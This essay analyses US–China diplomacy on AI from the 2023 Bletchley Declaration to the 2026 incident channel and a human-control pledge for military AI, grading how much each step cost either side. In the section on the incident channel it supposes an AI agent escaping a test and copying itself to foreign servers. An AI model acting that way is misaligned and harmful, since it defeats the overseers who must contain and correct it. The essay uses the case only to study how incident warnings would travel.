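On 1 November 2023 the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They promised to keep talking but set no limits. The next day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies on safety tests for new models.

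Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Xi attended even though Washington had tightened its chip controls less than a month earlier.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials who worked on technology led the American side, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. There was no joint statement. In August the two governments discussed a second round, but it had not happened by the time Biden left office.

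Asia Society attributes this to the lack of institutions behind the Geneva channel. Another possible reason, suggested by the two accounts of the meeting, is that the Americans had come mainly to discuss the dangers of AI, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss chip controls, which Washington considered non-negotiable. Both explanations could be right, and the American election six months later may also have played a part.

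### New York and Lima

In 2024, China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was on helping poorer countries develop and use the technology. Neither covered military AI. Co-sponsoring a rival's resolution gives the rival some credit, which is a real concession only for a government that cares a great deal about status.

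On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two governments' most specific joint statement on AI to date. But the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it. Only China's commitment was new, and Beijing gave up nothing by making it unless it had been planning to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

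The US government announced another round of chip controls about two weeks later. The dispute over chips didn't prevent agreements like these, in which each side gave up so little that neither had much reason to refuse them in protest.

### The lull of 2025

The official dialogue stopped when Trump took office in January 2025. In February, China signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and the United States refused to. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. By April the two countries were in a trade war. In July, the United States published its plan for winning the AI race, and China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

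Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a trade truce. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the two countries could work together, but they did not set up any talks on it.

The danger from AI did not shrink between Lima and Busan, and if anything it grew as models became more capable. Anyone forecasting from the shared danger alone would have expected the talks to continue or grow, and would have been wrong for more than a year. China's cooperation on fentanyl similarly stopped and restarted for reasons that had little to do with drugs.

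### How the talks restarted

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for discussion between the two governments. American specialists were more cautious. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of their views, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The White House presented the visit mainly as an economic success. The full title of its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), also includes a promise to deliver for American workers, farmers and industry.

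The leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI, and by July officials were planning to hold them in September, before Xi's return visit. These would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The officials would discuss the risks of frontier models and tensions over AI competition. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, so the Americans were now also raising a dispute over advantage.

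The dialogue took place in the United States that September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who called it the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", wording that allows for the earlier talks in Geneva. The spokesman listed tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils among the other subjects, but did not say what the AI discussion covered. Bessent, who led the American side, called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

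Discussing AI through the trade channel helps because senior officials on both sides already use that channel and care whether it works. But it also ties the AI talks to the trade relationship. If the tariff truce collapsed, the same officials would have to decide whether to keep meeting about AI, and they would probably be angry with each other.

### Two accounts of the same agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September 2026. According to China's record of the talks, as reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. When the visit ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation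 On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the text from China's State Council.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

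The texts match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. The names differ because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and wants American documents to say "super intelligence" instead. Specialists normally use that term for AI far beyond human ability, but here it means AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported, but Beijing's text kept the old one. Although trivial, the disagreement is a reason to check any American account of what Xi has agreed to against a Chinese one.

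Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi stressed human control. A Chinese official later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing therefore seems to want the talks to help AI develop as well as to make it safer, and an agenda of "risks and benefits" lets each government discuss whichever it prefers.

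AI was a small part of the summit. The leaders extended the trade truce by two months and discussed tariffs and Iran. They also agreed on a memorandum to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. If that military link works, it may matter as much as the AI channel in an accident involving an AI weapon.

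### What nobody has said about the channel

Each government's announcement describes the incident channel in one sentence, whereas the 1963 hotline memorandum specified the equipment and who would maintain it. Bessent later said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

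Staffing matters because private companies will usually know about an accident first. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company escapes from a test on a Saturday night and starts copying itself to servers in California. An engineer has to notice and tell a manager, the company has to tell a regulator, and the regulator has to find somebody with authority to warn the Americans. If each of those four steps has a 70% chance of happening in time, the warning has only a 24% chance of leaving China by Sunday night. A well-staffed channel would make the last step more likely but not the first three, which depend on each country's own rules for reporting incidents.

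The threshold for a warning is hard to set. Suppose American companies have 200 minor incidents a year and two that could do serious damage in China. A low threshold that catches both serious incidents and 5% of the minor ones would produce 12 warnings, one in six of them about a serious incident. A stricter threshold that catches one serious incident and 1% of the minor ones would produce three warnings, one in three of them about a serious incident. Chinese officials would take those warnings more seriously, but they would not hear about the other serious incident. Any threshold involves this tradeoff, and the two governments may prefer different thresholds. Each would like to hear about nearly everything that goes wrong on the other side and report very little of what goes wrong on its own.

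It is also unclear what a government would be allowed to do with a warning it receives. A useful warning has to describe how the AI system is behaving and perhaps which weakness it has exploited, and an intelligence agency would be interested in both. The sender may therefore want a promise that the receiver will use the information only to protect itself, but such a promise would be hard to verify. The receiver would want to know whether it could ask follow-up questions.

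The difference in names could also lead to disagreement about which incidents deserve a call. An American official might take "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most advanced systems, while a Chinese official might read "AI incidents" to include deepfake fraud. A short list of examples would settle most such disagreements, and the two governments may have agreed on one privately.

### Shenzhen and the November round

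On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

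Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, the kind of move Xiao had asked both governments to avoid just before they met. Beijing did not call off the summit, and Trump and Xi met as planned on 19 November.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, and that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's two remarks are compatible if the guardrails require very little.

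Bessent described the most specific result the next day, in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded the pledge in more than one way, saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target during a battle, while the second would cover little more than the order to begin a war or a large attack.

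Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition. That is true of the narrow version, since generals in both countries would want to approve a major operation anyway. The broad version would affect competition a great deal, because a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't. The two armed forces can therefore be expected to keep the narrow version and ignore the broad one. Even the narrow version would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought.

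Both versions come from the American side. A headline in the Chinese business publication Caixin reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, a broader idea he had expressed many times before. Neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to the 28 November headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

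It is not clear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne after the summit mentions no separate session of officials. Officials could have met quietly, as they did on nuclear weapons earlier in the year. Washington could also count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November". But a conversation between presidents is no substitute for specialists comparing how they test models, and if that was the whole round, the dialogue was already falling short of what Bessent had said it would do.

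Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Talks without a pause

Bessent has been the main American advocate of talks, but he has rejected a pause because he thinks China wouldn't observe one. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

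These positions are consistent, because a warning about an escaped system doesn't slow anybody's research and a shared way of testing for weapons knowledge slows it very little. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes Bessent telling his New York audience that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. He has in effect offered talks on the dangers the countries share but not on the areas where they compete.

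Bessent's argument against a pause shows that he thinks China is very unlikely to hold back, but not how dangerous he thinks AI is. In RAND's model of the race to AGI, a government that is certain its rival will accelerate does best by accelerating too, however large the shared harm. Someone who thought AI might kill millions could therefore make the same argument.

That belief is also hard to correct, because Washington has not publicly offered to slow down if Beijing does the same under inspection, and so has learned little about how Beijing would respond. Beijing rejected the American calls for a slowdown in September, which supports Bessent's guess, but those calls came from people outside the government. Beijing might well have rejected a formal offer with inspections too, though nobody has tested this.

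### What the unofficial talks contributed

Experts met unofficially before the two governments did, and also while the governments weren't talking. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Officials on both sides knew about the meetings. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had been running since 2019. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought together scientists including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

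Track II dialogues came before the official ones, but that is weak evidence that they led to them, since the governments might have agreed to talk in 2023 anyway. Better evidence would be an idea that appeared first in unofficial talks and later in an official agreement. Human control of nuclear weapons is a weak example because, although experts from both countries had discussed it for years, the American government had adopted the idea by 2022 and was pressing for it through its own diplomats. The red line on self-copying systems would be a much better example, but it has not appeared in any published US–China agreement.

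The unofficial dialogues made their clearest contribution in 2025, when the official channel was inactive. Scientists from both countries met in Shanghai that July and again called for international work to keep advanced AI under control. Such meetings could not bring the governments back to the subject sooner, but they meant that some people on each side still knew their counterparts when the governments did return. After the Washington summit, experts at Brookings were again discussing practical steps for the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The unofficial side therefore had plenty of ideas ready, but nobody with the power to carry them out.

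### Why the talks resumed

Neither government's basic interests seem to have changed between 2025 and 2026. Washington still wanted to win the AI race and kept tightening its chip rules, and Xi had been saying since 2023 that AI should stay under human control. The better explanations are that the danger had become easier to see, or that both leaders needed something to announce because they wanted a successful summit and a lasting trade truce.

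| Leaders' meeting | Trade truce | Recent AI scare | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | No | No single event, but a year of public worry | Promise of talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | No | No | Nuclear statement |
| Busan, October 2025 | Agreed there | No | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | In force | Mythos, a month earlier | Promise of talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Extended | Mythos and later models | Dialogue and incident channel |
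| Shenzhen, November 2026 | In force | The same | Talk of guardrails and a military pledge |

Busan is the most useful case. The two leaders met there wanting a good result and agreed on a truce, but they set up nothing on AI. Seven months later, with the truce still in force, the same two leaders agreed to start talks on AI. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in between, which supports MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the model was the turning point. However, relations in general had also improved since Busan, and leaders are expected to announce more at a state visit than at a short meeting at an airbase.

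The Woodside and Lima summits show that a scare wasn't always necessary. Biden's officials already wanted to talk about AI, so a summit was enough. Trump's administration came to office hostile to the whole subject, and it probably took a visible danger to change that. On this reading, Mythos gave the administration a reason to talk about AI when the summits provided the occasion. The two governments agreed nearly every step in the record at a leaders' meeting or as a direct result of one, and they made very little progress in between.

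Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times instead argued that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. But Trump and Xi had agreed on talks in May, before the conference. A more general fear of losing the lead might still have contributed, since a country that is less sure of winning has more reason to want insurance. But a government seeking insurance would normally offer some limits of its own, and Washington offered none.

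The trade truce may soon provide better evidence. It was due to expire in January 2027 unless the two sides extended it again. If it lapsed and the AI dialogue continued, that would suggest both governments feared AI risk enough to keep talking during a trade dispute. If the dialogue stopped too, the summit explanation would look stronger.

### Words, channels and conduct

No step since 2023 has required a large enough sacrifice from either government to count as high cooperation on RAND's scale. The grades below for each step are based on RAND's definitions, though someone else might reasonably grade one or two differently.

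| Step | Kind | Visible cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Words | None | Low |
| Woodside promise, 2023 | Words | None | Low |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Words | A little credit for the rival | Low |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Channel that met once | Officials' time | Medium, barely |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Words | Almost none | Low |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Channel | Officials' time | Medium, barely |
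| Incident channel, 2026 | Channel, agreed but not known to be working | None yet | Low so far |
| Military pledge, 2026 | Words, from one side's account | None | Low |

No step in these dealings is known to have changed what either country does with AI. No company has publicly delayed a model because of a Chinese or American warning, and neither government has described changing a military procedure to suit the other. Some changes could be secret, since a warning passed through the incident channel might never become public, especially if it worked.

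The Geneva talks count as "medium" cooperation because the two governments negotiated and then failed to follow through. The whole record since 2023 would count as "medium" for the same reason, so a forecast of "medium" cooperation on AI is easy to fulfil. The forecast for incident warnings came true in the weakest sense as soon as officials began to discuss a channel, and it would still be true in that sense if they never used one.

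Most of the subjects the two governments have agreed to discuss are ones where shared danger outweighs competitive advantage: human control of nuclear weapons, misuse, and serious accidents. They have agreed on nothing about cyber operations against each other or the pace of frontier AI, where advantage matters more. This pattern matches the earlier forecasts for six AI issues, but most of this record was already public when those forecasts were made, so the match can't count as a successful prediction.

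How little a measure requires of the two governments explains the pattern at least as well as shared danger does. Keeping terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen is rated "yes" for alignment but has produced only a place on the agenda, while incident warnings are rated only "mixed" but have produced the one new mechanism. A channel requires almost nothing until somebody has to use it, whereas serious work on pathogens would mean sharing sensitive tests or asking Chinese companies to restrict their open models.

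Separating the two explanations would require a case where the danger is shared and cooperation demands a real sacrifice. Examples could include joint tests of whether AI models help people make pathogens, or an American warning to Beijing about an embarrassing accident at a leading AI company before Beijing had found out.
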